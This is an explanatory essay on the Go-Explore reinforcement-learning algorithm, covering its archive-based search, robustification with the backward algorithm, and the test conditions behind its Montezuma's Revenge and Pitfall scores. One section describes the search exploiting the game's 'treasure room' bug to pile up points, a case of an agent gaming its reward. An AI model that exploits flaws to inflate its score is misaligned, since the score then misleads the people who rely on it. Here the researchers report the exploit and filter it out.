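The search phase uses no neural network. It does not estimate the value of actions or learn skills such as jumping over a skull. It runs on ordinary processors (22 cores in the 2019 experiments) and explores from a batch of 100 or 1,000 cells at a time. It produces a collection of open-loop action sequences.

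### What counts as a new place

The search depends heavily on how Go-Explore groups states into cells. If every slightly different screen had its own cell, the archive would fill with nearly identical states from the first room. If very different situations shared a cell, Go-Explore would keep only one of them and might discard the one that led further.

The version without domain knowledge shrinks each screen to a greyscale image 11 pixels wide and 8 high, with 8 possible intensities. Two screens belong to the same cell if their shrunken images are identical. The Atari screen is 160 by 210 pixels, so each pixel of the small image averages a block of roughly 15 by 26. A small movement by the player's character often leaves the small image unchanged, but walking across the room changes it.

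This method needs no facts about keys or rooms, but the researchers did tune it to the game by trying many image sizes and numbers of intensity levels and keeping those that worked best. "Without domain knowledge" therefore means only that the program receives no labelled facts about the game.

In their 2020 work, the researchers automated this choice. Their program regularly tests different image sizes and numbers of intensities on a sample of recent screens, and scores each option by

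*O* = *H* / √(|*n*/*T* − 1| + 1)

Here *n* is the number of cells that the sample would fill and *T* is the target number. *H* measures how evenly the screens are spread over those cells and equals 1 when they are spread perfectly evenly. The denominator is 1 when *n* equals *T* and rises to 2 when *n* is four times *T*, halving the score. The program therefore looks for a grouping that is neither too fine nor too coarse, and it can change the grouping as the search reaches new parts of a game.

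The version with domain knowledge defines a cell by the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level and the rooms where the character found the keys it now holds. Two states with the same values share a cell even if the screen looks different, for example because an enemy has moved. The researchers extracted these facts from the screen with simple hand-written code rather than from the emulator's memory. For instance, they could locate the character by searching for a shade of red that appears nowhere else. Go-Explore uses this domain knowledge to find routes, but the network then trained to play the game receives only the screen as input.

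### Choosing where to resume

Go-Explore gives each cell a weight and chooses cells with probability proportional to their weights. In the 2019 version without domain knowledge, the weight was approximately

*W* = 1 + 0.1/√*c* + 0.3/√*s*

where *c* is the number of times Go-Explore has chosen the cell and *s* the number of times it has visited it. A small constant prevents division by zero and gives a cell that Go-Explore has never chosen an extra weight of about 3.2. The square roots recall the count-based exploration bonus, but a bonus has to train a policy to go somewhere, whereas this weight only decides where the next exploration starts.

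Go-Explore favours newly discovered cells but otherwise chooses almost evenly. A new cell has a weight of about 4.5, which drops to 1.4 once Go-Explore has chosen it. A cell it has chosen 100 times and visited 10,000 times still has a weight of about 1.01. The researchers say that weighting worked better than choosing evenly in preliminary experiments, but they did not publish the data.

With domain knowledge, the 2019 version ignored the counts and weighted cells using facts about the game. Each cell started with a weight of 1. It gained 0.3 for each missing neighbour to the left or right and 0.1 for each one above or below, since a gap in the archive suggests unexplored territory. It gained 10 if no other cell at the same position held more keys. Go-Explore then divided the weight by 10 for each level the cell was behind the furthest level reached.

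These numbers encode a good deal of knowledge about Montezuma's Revenge. Because keys open doors, a cell with the most keys for its position was about eleven times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise complete one with fewer keys. A cell two levels behind was a hundredth as likely to be chosen as a similar one on the furthest level reached. Lehman and colleagues called the domain knowledge minimal. That is a fair description of the facts extracted from the screen, but less fair of the selection rule, which also depends on knowing how those facts relate to progress in the game.

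The 2020 version replaced most of this with a simpler weight, 1/√(*s* + 1), where *s* is the number of explorations in which Go-Explore visited the cell. This favours rarely visited cells much more strongly. A cell visited once is about 70 times as likely to be chosen as one visited 10,000 times. For Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, the researchers kept the bonuses for keys and missing neighbours and the preference for the furthest level, but cut the key bonus from 10 to 1.

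### Three ways to return

Go-Explore can return to a cell in three ways, which make different demands on the environment.

| Way of returning | What it requires | Cost of each return |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved state | Software that can save and reload its complete state | Almost nothing |
| Replay the stored actions | A deterministic environment with the same starting state | Every step of the route |
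| Run a trained policy | A policy that can reach the chosen cell reliably | Every step of the route, failed attempts and the training itself |

The experiments of 2018 and 2019 used *state restoration*, which loads a saved emulator state to return the agent instantly to where it was. Lehman and colleagues reported that this solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying the actions. They stressed that restoration only makes the search faster, and that Go-Explore can work without it. The third method, which also works in a stochastic environment, was then only a proposal.

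In the 2019 paper, successful runs without domain knowledge finished level 1 after an average of 640 million game frames. According to the paper's calculations, replaying every route instead of restoring saved states would have raised this to 33 billion, about 52 times as many. With domain knowledge, the figures were 58 million and 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 26. Restoring states saves more frames as the search moves further into the game, because the routes back get longer relative to the exploration that follows. By level 10, the version with domain knowledge had used 561 million frames and would have needed 139 billion with replay, almost 250 times as many.

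These figures matter when comparing Go-Explore with other agents, which have to play through the early rooms every time they practise in a later one. Go-Explore without domain knowledge reached the end of level 1 with a third of the roughly two billion frames that most RND experiments used, not counting the frames needed to return to stored states. Counting those frames, it would have needed more than 16 times as many as the RND experiments.

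### How much of the saving depends on determinism

Returning to stored states can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs. Suppose a game consists of 20 obstacles in a row, random play passes each one half the time, and any failure ends the game. An agent that always starts from the beginning has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing all 20 in a single game, so it needs about a million games on average. If it can resume from the last obstacle it passed, it needs an average of two tries per obstacle, or 40 in total.

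Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, analysed a similar problem called the blind cliff walk. At each of *N* positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge, and the only reward is at the end. Random play from the start needs on the order of 2*ᴺ* steps to reach the reward. They started the agent near the end of a recorded successful walk and gradually moved the starting point back, which reduced the learning time to the order of *N*². For 20 positions, 2*ᴺ* is about a million and *N*² is 400. Their method needs someone to supply a successful walk, whereas Go-Explore has to find one itself.

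In the example with 20 obstacles, the figure of 40 holds only if the agent can jump straight back to its last success. If it has to replay its route, it must pass all the earlier obstacles on every try at a new one, so it faces 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 obstacles in total. If it started over each time without a route to replay, it would face about 2.1 million, since an average game ends after two obstacles. Replay therefore achieves nearly all of the reduction, and restoration cuts the remaining total by about a factor of ten.

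Replay needs determinism, but the agent can save almost as many games without it if passing an obstacle is a matter of skill. Suppose a trained policy passes each known obstacle 95% of the time. Some games end on the way back, so the expected number of games rises from 40 to about 68, or to about 130 if the policy is 90% reliable. These figures leave out the training the policy needs. Still, the agent avoids the million games because it records how far it got and can usually get there again.

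If every obstacle instead remains a coin toss whatever the player does, knowing the route doesn't help, and an agent that has to play its way back needs about a million games again. An agent that can restore saved states still needs only 40 tries, because it saves the game after passing each obstacle and so has to pass each one only once. But the route it finds would succeed only once in a million games when played from the start.

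The researchers illustrate the same danger with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. The safe route is a bridge some distance away. If it can restore saved states, the robot can save its progress after each lucky step between the cars and eventually get across. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so Go-Explore stores it and discards the safe one. No policy could learn to follow the shorter route reliably in new traffic. In the 2020 paper, the researchers say that such unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

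The example also assumes that the agent detects each success and resumes from the latest one. An agent that chose evenly among all its saved points would need about ten times as many tries, because most tries would start behind the last obstacle passed. If the points on either side of an obstacle fell into the same cell, the agent might not detect that it had passed the obstacle.

Access to the emulator does not produce good results by itself. UCT, a standard planning algorithm, can try out future actions in the emulator before choosing one, yet it scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge. It plans afresh after each action, and if the nearest reward is further ahead than it searches, it has nothing to guide its choice. Another planner, Fractal Monte Carlo, favours unfamiliar states as well as rewards and reached 5,600 points. It also plans afresh after each action, and can move back and forth between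 the same few states indefinitely.

The Uber researchers attribute Go-Explore's advantage over these planners mainly to its permanent archive. This is plausible, since all three can use saved states but only Go-Explore keeps a record of where it has been throughout the search. However, the planners differ from it in other ways, including how they group states, so the comparison does not isolate the archive's effect.

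### Search results on Montezuma's Revenge

The 2019 paper reports the search phase's results separately from those of the trained networks. All the scores below come from stored routes in a deterministic game.

| | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 50 |
| Game frames per run | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Runs that finished level 1 | 57 | 50 |
| Average number of rooms found | 35 | 238 |
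| Average number of levels finished | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Average best score | 57,439 | 148,220 |

Without domain knowledge, only one of the 100 runs also finished level 2. The runs that finished level 1 took an average of 10.8 hours to do so on a single machine. The number of cells was still rising steadily when the researchers stopped the runs, so longer runs would probably have got further. Lehman and colleagues had reported slightly better results in November 2018, when runs found an average of 37 rooms and 65% of them finished level 1.

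Domain knowledge cut the average number of frames needed to finish level 1 by a factor of 11, and every run that used it finished at least seven levels. Over the whole experiment, however, these runs took about 75 hours, compared with 27 for the runs without it, even though they played half as many frames. They found more cells and longer routes, so the program spent more and more time choosing among the cells and copying the routes.

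Go-Explore's search found its way through nine levels without getting much better at playing them, because it carries over little from one place to another. It needed about 69 million frames to get from the end of level 2 to the end of level 3, then between 59 and 69 million for each of the next four levels. Those levels are nearly identical to level 3, so a player who has mastered it should get through them quickly. But the level number is part of the cell, so the search treats each new level as entirely new territory, and it has no neural network that could apply what worked before.

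These results are not directly comparable with RND's average of 11,347, which came from a policy trained under sticky actions. A fairer comparison is with planners that could also use the emulator, such as UCT and Fractal Monte Carlo. Compared with them, Go-Explore was a very large advance in searching a deterministic game.

### The treasure-room bug

The average score of 57,439 without domain knowledge is surprisingly high for runs that mostly finished one level or none. Routes that stop at the end of level 3 score between 35,200 and 51,900, or roughly 12,000 to 17,000 points a level. Most of the extra points came from a programming error in the original game.

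Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each before the game moves to the next level. After a particular sequence of actions, the game fails to advance and gems keep appearing. Go-Explore found this obscure bug, which players called the "treasure room curse", without help. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route exploited it.

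Go-Explore's rule for updating the archive makes this outcome likely. Once a route has triggered the bug, staying in the room and collecting another gem produces a higher score for the same cells. The new route replaces the old one, and Go-Explore can then continue from it and collect more gems. The runs with domain knowledge spent less time on the bug because their selection rule strongly favoured the furthest level reached, and none of their highest-scoring routes used the bug.

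The researchers did not want to train networks on routes whose scores came from the bug, so they kept only the routes that ended on the highest level in the archive and chose the best-scoring one. This works because the bug traps the player in the treasure room, so a route that reached the next level cannot have triggered it on the level before. The filter relies on the level number, which is domain knowledge. The search "without domain knowledge" did not use this number to find routes, but the researchers needed it to choose which ones to use for training.

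The filter affected only the routes passed to the second phase, and the published search average still includes the points from the bug. In 2020, a revised search without domain knowledge averaged 24,758 points after two billion frames. That version counted a score only once a game had ended, which would leave out a route that was still collecting gems. It also used different cells and selection weights, so the bug may not explain the whole difference between the two averages.

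## Turning a stored route into a policy that tolerates randomness

Go-Explore's search produces lists of actions, which cannot react to events in the game. In the second phase, *robustification*, the Uber researchers train a neural network on the stored routes, with randomness present, until it scores well using only the screen. They use Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm for this training. The algorithm worked reliably on Montezuma's Revenge once it had several routes, but it needed more game frames than a single search, and at first it failed on the longest Pitfall routes.

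### What a stored route lacks

A stored route cannot correct for even a small delay. If a late action leaves the character slightly short of the rolling skull, the route still makes it jump at the planned step. Lehman and colleagues reported that their routes failed even when the only disturbance was a few idle frames at the start.

To tolerate delays, a player must know what to do in states near the route. It has to wait if the skull is late and step back if it has drifted towards an edge. A stored route helps it learn this by identifying states worth practising from. According to *First return, then explore*, the routes remain useful under randomness as long as following them approximately still earns a high score.

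Lehman and colleagues thought any reliable method of learning from demonstrations would work. They chose the backward algorithm because its code was public and it had already succeeded on Montezuma's Revenge with a human demonstration.

### The backward algorithm

The algorithm needs a recorded game, called the demonstration, with saved emulator states along the way. It then works through four steps:

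1. Start the agent from a saved state near the end of the demonstration.
2. Let it play from there many times, and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its score.
3. When at least 20% of its attempts score as much as the demonstration did from that point on, move the start slightly earlier.
4. Repeat until the agent starts from the beginning of the game.

Salimans and Chen illustrate this with the first key. The agent starts in front of the key and has to learn a single jump. Next it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of the skull, then on the rope above. At each stage it has only one new thing to learn, because it can already do the rest.

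Salimans and Chen trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. They ran 1,024 copies of the game at once, each starting from a slightly different point. Other researchers had started agents from demonstration states without working backwards, or had moved the start on a fixed schedule. Salimans and Chen also tried a fixed schedule, but found that for difficult games they needed to move the start in response to the agent's progress.

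The agent trains to maximise the score and does not have to copy the demonstration's actions. Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Their agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds and used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known would reappear after a while.

Every practice game begins by loading a saved state. As Irpan pointed out, Go-Explore therefore relies on state restoration in its second phase as well as in its search. Other methods of learning from demonstrations at the time did not need to restore states. An agent could instead replay the demonstration without randomness up to the starting point, but this would be very slow. Salimans and Chen's recording lasted about 15 minutes, or 54,000 frames, so the agent would replay 27,000 frames on average before each attempt.

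The backward algorithm does not by itself produce an agent that copes with randomness. Salimans and Chen trained their agent without sticky actions. When they added random idle frames at the start, it still matched or beat the demonstration's score in most games. But with sticky actions, its average score fell by about 87%, to 10,000. Replacing 1% of its choices with random actions reduced the average to 8,400. Salimans and Chen observed informally that human players' scores also fell under such disturbances, but by less.

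The Uber researchers therefore added randomness during training. In November 2018 they used a random number of idle frames at the start, and in December they repeated the training with sticky actions. The saved states still came from a deterministic game, but play involved chance once the agent took over.

### Success rates and cost

Salimans and Chen could not measure how reliable their method was, because one training run took 128 graphics processors two weeks and used about 50 billion frames. They reported that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge never succeeded. Training from a single demonstration was also unreliable in the Uber researchers' 2019 experiments, where 40% of attempts succeeded. All five of their runs with ten demonstrations succeeded.

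The improvement is unlikely to be luck, even with only five runs. If the success rate had remained at 40%, all five runs would have succeeded only about 1% of the time. The true rate could still be well below 100%, since a method that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time.

Training on several demonstrations probably helps because an agent that cannot master a difficult jump on one route can make progress on another. The agent can also aim for the best score among the demonstrations while learning from the rest. Go-Explore can generate as many demonstrations as training requires, whereas Salimans and Chen had to record theirs by hand.

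Training a policy to play a route reliably took about 4.35 billion frames, while a single search took 1.2 billion without domain knowledge and 600 million with it. In *First return, then explore*, however, the searches that supplied demonstrations took more frames in total than the training. A typical game used ten searches of two billion frames each, followed by ten billion frames of training. A frame of search still takes less computation than a frame of training, because the search does not run or train a neural network.

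By then, the researchers had changed the backward algorithm in several ways:

- The start moved earlier once 10% of attempts succeeded, instead of 20%.
- An attempt failed if the agent fell more than 50 frames behind the demonstration.
- An agent that matched the demonstration kept playing for a random number of extra frames, usually a few dozen but sometimes about a thousand.
- The normal start of the game served as an eleventh, "virtual" demonstration.

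The searches found routes with above-human scores in all 55 Atari games tested, but the researchers trained networks on only 11 of them. They considered training on the other 44 too expensive, since existing algorithms already played those games well.

The second phase was also reliable on the simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Of 200 training runs, 198 produced a policy that succeeded more than 98.5% of the time. Each search took 20 million frames, while the successful training runs took up to two billion. A single search found very different solutions, such as throwing the object onto the shelf or setting it down gently, so the researchers could take several demonstrations from it. Longer searches produced shorter routes, which were easier to train on.

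### The long routes in Pitfall

In Pitfall, the search with domain knowledge visited all 255 rooms and collected more than 60,000 points. But in November 2018, Lehman and colleagues could reliably train networks only on routes worth a little over 21,000 points. They suspected that training failed on longer routes because many rooms look identical but may require different actions.

Suppose a route crosses one room from left to right and, much later, climbs down a ladder in another room that looks exactly the same. A stored list of actions can handle both rooms because it contains "right" at one step and "down" at another. A policy that sees only the current screen has to treat both rooms alike. If it picks each action half the time, it gets both rooms right in a quarter of games. With ten such pairs of rooms, and no chance to correct a mistake, it would complete the route about once in a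 million games.

The search did not have this problem because its domain knowledge included the room number. The trained network received only the screen, so it could not distinguish some places that the search had treated as separate cells.

Salimans and Chen had also failed to train an agent on a full demonstration of Pitfall or Gravitar. They suggested a different reason, which was that important details are hard to see on the shrunken screens the agent receives. They found both games hard to play from such screens themselves, and larger networks helped somewhat. They also could not find a level of randomness that let the agent keep discovering better actions without making too many mistakes to finish a long game.

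This failure was overcome in 2020, when networks trained on routes from a search with domain knowledge averaged 102,571 points on Pitfall, close to the maximum of 112,000. The networks still received only the screen as input, and the rooms looked as alike as before. Their recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier steps, could have helped them tell identical rooms apart by how the agent got there. But the researchers had also revised the backward algorithm and trained the networks for 15 billion frames, so the result does not show whether identical rooms had been the main obstacle.

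### Whether the networks memorise

A network that practises from known routes in an unchanging game can easily memorise them. On Montezuma's Revenge, training started from points along a handful of successful routes, and the ladders, doors and keys were always in the same places. Salimans and Chen observed that much of their agent's play mirrored the demonstration. Its large drop in score under sticky actions also suggests that it had learned the route much better than its surroundings.

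Even so, that agent could not have been replaying a list of actions. It chose actions at a different rate from the recording and with some randomness, so it almost never reached exactly the same states as the demonstration and had to respond similarly to similar states. Networks trained with sticky actions had to handle much more variation. In 2020, one of them often kept playing Montezuma's Revenge for 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours at normal speed, which would be impossible with a fixed list of actions under sticky actions.

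The networks also finished levels for which they had no stored route. In 2019, networks trained on routes through the first three levels of Montezuma's Revenge finished 49.7 levels on average. If the chance of finishing each further level is constant and only failure ends the game, an average of about 47 extra levels implies a success rate of roughly 98% per level. This figure is rough, since some networks were probably much better than others.

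These extra levels repeat level 3 with different timing, so they are less new than an unfamiliar game would be. A network that has learned the layout of level 3 can use it to navigate level 40, but it must still react to enemies and traps at different moments, which a stored route cannot do.

The 49.7 levels are therefore good evidence that the networks learned closed-loop control. They provide little evidence about whether the networks could navigate a pyramid with a different layout, because Montezuma's Revenge has no other layouts to test them on.

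Scoring higher than the demonstrations is also evidence against simple copying, but an agent can do so in several ways. It can collect rewards the demonstration missed near its route, as Salimans and Chen's agent did with the extra diamonds, or follow the best of ten demonstrations and so beat their average. On most of the 11 games tested in 2020, the networks scored higher than the average search, and the researchers gave both explanations.

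In December 2018, a network trained on a Pitfall route worth 22,505 points scored 64,616 in its best game. Lehman and colleagues concluded that it had applied skills from the demonstration to new situations. That is a reasonable reading of such a large difference, but the average score in those experiments was 20,527, so the score in a typical game was no higher than the demonstration's.

### Routes that depend on luck

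The search also keeps whichever route works best in a deterministic game, which may be a poor choice once chance is involved, and no amount of training will fix that. Irpan's example is an archer with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wider one worth 50. In a deterministic game, the archer can hit the tiny bullseye every time once they have found the right shot, but in strong, unpredictable wind the wider target is the better choice.

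Irpan gives no hit rates, but suppose the best archer in the wind hits the tiny bullseye 10% of the time and the wide one 90% of the time.

| Target | Points | Score in the deterministic game | Chance of a hit in wind | Average score in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Wide | 50 | 50 | 90% | 45 |

Go-Explore's search would store the shot at the tiny bullseye because it scores 100 rather than 50. In the wind, though, that shot earns less than a quarter as much on average as the 50-point shot. It would be the better choice only if the archer hit the bullseye more than 45% of the time.

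The backward algorithm would not easily correct this mistake. PPO increases the average score, so the agent might well discover that the wide target gives a higher average. But the demonstration earned 100 points, so an attempt that earns 50 counts as a failure unless the agent can make up the difference elsewhere. If it keeps aiming at the tiny bullseye, it succeeds 10% of the time, which is below the 20% that Salimans and Chen required. In either case the starting point would stop moving back, and the agent would never learn the earlier part of the game. Uber's later threshold of 10% would put the agent on the borderline. Ten demonstrations would not help if they came from ten searches that all preferred the higher score.

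The same weakness appears even when both routes earn the same points, as in the Uber researchers' example of a robot crossing a busy highway. The search discards the safe bridge for the shorter route between the cars, so the robot's demonstration depends on where every car was in one run.

Montezuma's Revenge seems to contain few traps of this kind. Its enemies move in regular patterns, so a player who arrives late can often wait for the next safe moment and continue along the same route. The trained networks' high scores support this, as does the researchers' statement that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

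The results on other games are more mixed. In 2020, networks trained and tested with sticky actions scored at least as much as the average search in eight of the 11 games. They scored 43% less in Gravitar, 26% less in Venture and 3% less in Solaris. Some of the routes in these games may have depended on luck. But the networks may also have failed to learn repeatable routes, especially in Gravitar, where Salimans and Chen had already struggled with training. Both explanations are consistent with the averages.

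One possible remedy is to give the second phase a more varied set of routes. Lehman and colleagues noted that the search can produce many different solutions, and a network could learn from whichever ones still succeed under the added randomness. On the highway, this would work only if the search kept the bridge route even after finding a shorter one.

The other proposal was to search with randomness present from the start, and the researchers built and tested this version in 2020. They replaced state restoration with a network that receives the current screen and a cell to reach. The network did poorly in early trials when its goal was far away, so the program gives it the cells along the stored route one at a time. The network earns a reward of 1 for each intermediate cell and 3 for the last. Reaching any of the next ten cells on the route counts as progress, so the agent doesn't have to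 follow the route exactly. Sticky actions apply throughout, and the network needs no separate robustification afterwards.

This version can reveal that a route depends on luck, because the agent must keep returning to the places it has found. For example, an archer who hit the tiny bullseye once would miss it on nine out of ten later attempts. The researchers say this makes it possible to detect such cases early and take steps to avoid them. Detection would not be enough if the archive still replaced a safe route whenever a lucky one scored higher, so the archive could instead rank routes by their average score over repeated attempts.

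With domain knowledge, the version trained under randomness averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, above the human average in both games. Go-Explore can therefore learn to play them well without a deterministic search. The scores are weaker evidence that it can avoid routes that depend on luck, because luck had caused little trouble even in the deterministic searches. The researchers suggested that the method might also cope with random rewards, but did not test this. Irpan's archer faces random rewards, since the same shot sometimes earns 100 points and sometimes nothing.

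## How Go-Explore's score changed with the test conditions

Between November 2018 and February 2021, the Uber researchers published five pairs of average scores on Montezuma's Revenge for networks trained on routes from a deterministic search. Each pair has one score without domain knowledge, ranging from 19,540 to 43,791, and one with it, ranging from 72,543 to 1,731,645. Between pairs, the researchers changed the randomness in the test, the randomness in robustification, the amount of training, or more than one of these.

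| Result | Randomness in robustification | Randomness in the test | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | No-op starts | No-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| 3 December 2018, same networks | No-op starts | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| 12 December 2018, retrained | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| *Go-Explore*, 2019 | Both | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 |
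| *First return, then explore*, 2021 | Sticky actions | Both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

*First return, then explore*, as published in 2021, confirms the score of 43,791 and rounds the other to "over 1.7 million". The exact figure for the higher score comes from the paper's 2020 preprint.

### The same networks under sticky actions

Lehman and colleagues tested their first networks with no-op starts. They said that they had followed the usual convention and had not known that researchers were moving to sticky actions. On 3 December they tested the same networks under sticky actions, which the networks had never met in training. The average fell by 45% without domain knowledge and by 85% with it. (Their post lists the two new averages in the opposite order. This is almost certainly a slip, since it would mean that the weaker networks had doubled their score on a harder test.)

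Sticky actions soon disrupt any fixed list of actions, so a network that still averaged 19,540 must have been reacting to the screen rather than replaying a list. But it had learned to react in a game where every action takes effect at once, and some of what it learned depended on that timing.

Delays could make the game harder for any player, so the size of the fall does not measure memorisation either. Without domain knowledge, networks retrained with sticky actions averaged 33,836 under those conditions, only 4% below the November score. Sticky actions therefore reduce the score only slightly once a network has trained with them, and most of the 45% fall came from a lack of that training.

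Saying that the networks lacked practice is a weaker claim than saying that they memorised their routes. A driver used to sharp brakes may do badly in a car whose brakes respond late, without having memorised the road. The networks may have learned the exact timing of each jump along their routes, or they may have learned more general skills that assumed instant controls. Either would produce a large fall in score followed by a recovery, and only testing the networks in unfamiliar rooms could show which is right.

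Retraining recovered about 90% of the lost score for the networks without domain knowledge, but only 53% for those with it. The lower figure doesn't mean that the networks with domain knowledge had memorised more, because their scores came from finishing one level after another, so a small change in reliability had a large effect on the total. If a network finishes each level with probability *p* and its first failure ends the game, it finishes *p*/(1 − *p*) levels on average. The November networks finished 29 levels on average, which implies a success rate of about 97% per level. At the same number of points per level, an average score of 72,543 corresponds to about 4.5 levels, or a success rate of 82%. The retrained average of 281,264 corresponds to about 17 levels, or 95%, and Lehman and colleagues reported that these networks reached level 18.

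Measured this way, retraining recovered about 85% of the lost reliability, close to the figure for the networks without domain knowledge. The calculation is rough because it ignores differences between levels and between networks. But it shows why a percentage fall in score is a poor guide to how much worse an agent plays when the game can go on indefinitely.

Some of the recovery may also have come from extra training, because Lehman and colleagues let the December runs go on longer. A cleaner experiment would train two sets of networks on the same routes for the same number of frames, one with no-op starts and one with sticky actions, and then test each set both ways. The published results cover three of those four combinations, with unequal training, and don't include a test of the retrained networks with no-op starts alone.

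By 2019 the networks scored higher with sticky actions and no-op starts combined than the first networks had with no-op starts alone. The loss that remained in December 2018 was therefore not an unavoidable effect of sticky actions on this method. For the version without domain knowledge, part of the gain may have come from more demonstrations, since the November networks learned from four routes and the 2019 networks learned from ten.

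### What domain knowledge added

Domain knowledge affected the score more than the choice of test did. Across the five pairs of scores, the average was 4 to 40 times higher with domain knowledge, although every network played from the screen alone. The main reason is that the training routes went further. With domain knowledge, they covered all three distinct levels, so a network could keep scoring when the levels repeated. Most searches without it got no further than level 1, so their networks had no examples of how to play the later levels.

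Domain knowledge alone does not produce such scores. *First return, then explore* reports that an agent with a count-based exploration bonus and the same kind of domain knowledge scored 12,240, far below Go-Explore's score with or without that knowledge.

The score is also a weaker measure of an agent's progress than it seems. In 2019 the five networks trained without domain knowledge finished level 1 in 99.8% of test games, but only one reliably finished level 2. They still averaged 43,763 points, about what the domain-knowledge routes had earned by finishing three levels. Some of the extra points may have come from the treasure-room bug, which the researchers had filtered out of the training routes.

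### Best runs and the time limit

OpenAI's Gym, which the researchers used to run the games, stops each game after 400,000 frames by default, or about 1 hour 51 minutes at normal speed. Lehman and colleagues raised this limit in November 2018 to see what their networks could do. The announced best run, which scored over 2,000,000 points, lasted about three and a half hours and ended only when it reached the higher limit. They did not state which limit applied to the average score of 469,209, so the gain between November 2018 and the 2019 paper may be larger than it looks.

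In 2019 the researchers kept the default limit of 400,000 frames when measuring average scores, but removed it to see how far a network could go. Without the limit, their best run scored 18,003,200 points and finished 1,441 levels in 6.2 million frames, or nearly 29 hours of play. That score is 27 times the average of 666,474. The run earned about 2.9 points a frame, so at a steady pace it would have had about 1.16 million points after 400,000 frames. By that estimate, removing the limit accounts for a factor of about 15, and picking the best run accounts for a factor of less than two.

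The run is good evidence that a network could play for a very long time without losing all its lives. Its score is a poor comparison with other algorithms' averages, but the score table in *Go-Explore* lists it beside them, in a row marked "best". In their later paper, the researchers were stricter and excluded work that reported only a maximum score, because one lucky game can raise the maximum greatly.

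A time limit also changes what the score measures. Agents that rarely die all play for the same 400,000 frames, so the one that collects points fastest scores highest. The 2021 average of 1,731,645 is about 4.3 points a frame, 1.5 times the rate of the 2019 record run. With the limit removed, one of the 2021 networks often passed 40 million points. The human world record of 1,219,200 is a best result, so beating it with an average score, as the 2021 networks did, is a stronger achievement than beating it with one unlimited run.

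The *First return, then explore* preprint also describes a patch for an error in the emulator, the ALE. The game's score counter returns to zero at 1 million, and the ALE treated this as a penalty of 1 million points, which would teach an agent to avoid passing that score. It is unclear how much the error had lowered the 2019 average of 666,474, but the patch is another difference between the test conditions for that score and for the later 1,731,645.

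### Choosing the network and counting its training

A network's performance can collapse late in robustification, even after it has learned to play well. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, about every 13 million frames and chose among the checkpoints afterwards. In 2019 they tested 10 to 50 checkpoints from each run, retested the one with the highest score and reported only the retest result.

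The second test matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true average of 100, and each measured average is typically off by 10. The highest of the 50 will be about 122 through luck, while a second test of the same checkpoint will give about 100. In 2019 the second test included at least five games for each of the 31 possible no-op starts, and in the later paper it had 1,000 games.

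Retesting removes the luck from the measurement, but the result is still the score of the best network from any point in a training run. An average over the final networks, including those that had collapsed, would be lower and would estimate the score someone would get by running the method once and stopping at a fixed time.

The averages also come from few training runs, whose scores differed a good deal. The average of 666,474 in *Go-Explore* comes from five runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 461,016 to 915,557. Without domain knowledge, the interval is 36,718 to 50,196. The near-identical scores of 43,763 and 43,791 in the two papers are therefore partly a coincidence.

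The number of frames used in training is easy to understate, because each network learned from ten routes, each found by a separate search. In 2019 only 57% of searches without domain knowledge finished level 1, so ten usable routes required about 18 searches, or 21 billion frames. Robustification brought the total to about 25 billion. With domain knowledge, the total was about 11 billion. In the 2021 paper, the totals rose to 30 billion without domain knowledge and 20 billion with it. The score improved only with domain knowledge, by a factor of 2.6, and changes to the method and the emulator may have contributed as much to that gain as the extra training.

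### Why RND's 11,347 measured a different task

Lehman and colleagues presented Go-Explore's score of 35,410 as more than three times the previous record, RND's average of 11,347. The two scores came from different tests, since RND's agents faced sticky actions and Go-Explore's faced only no-op starts. The learning problems also differed. RND's agents trained with sticky actions and began every game in the first room, whereas Go-Explore searched a deterministic game using saved states.

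The December results removed the difference in testing but not the difference in training. The retrained networks scored 33,836, still three times RND's score on a similar test, so the easier test had not created the gap. The easier training might have, because although the networks had been retrained with sticky actions, the search that found their routes was still deterministic and still relied on saved states, which RND did not use. The comparison therefore could not show how much of the gap came from a better exploration method and how much from a game that was easier to search. Go-Explore also had a larger training budget than RND.

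Lehman and colleagues accepted much of this within a week. They limited their claim to the version of the game that requires randomness only in testing, and said RND held the record on the version that also requires it in training. The 2019 paper repeats this limit and notes beside its score table that many of the other algorithms had handled randomness throughout training. A reader who saw only the chart of past scores would still have thought all the algorithms were attempting the same task.

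### The disagreement over Agent57

In 2020 the Uber researchers in turn objected to DeepMind's test of Agent57, an algorithm that had just scored above the human average on all 57 games in a common Atari set. Go-Explore passed the human average on the last unsolved games at about the same time. *First return, then explore* describes Agent57's conditions as easier and "mostly deterministic" because its tests did not include sticky actions. The researchers excluded Agent57, and all other work tested only with no-op starts, from their definition of the state of the art.

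A supplement compares Go-Explore with Agent57 on 11 games. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore scored higher on seven of them, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it averaged 43,791 against Agent57's 9,352. Agent57 did better on Gravitar, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture. Agent57 had trained for 100 billion frames, against 30 billion for Go-Explore on most games.

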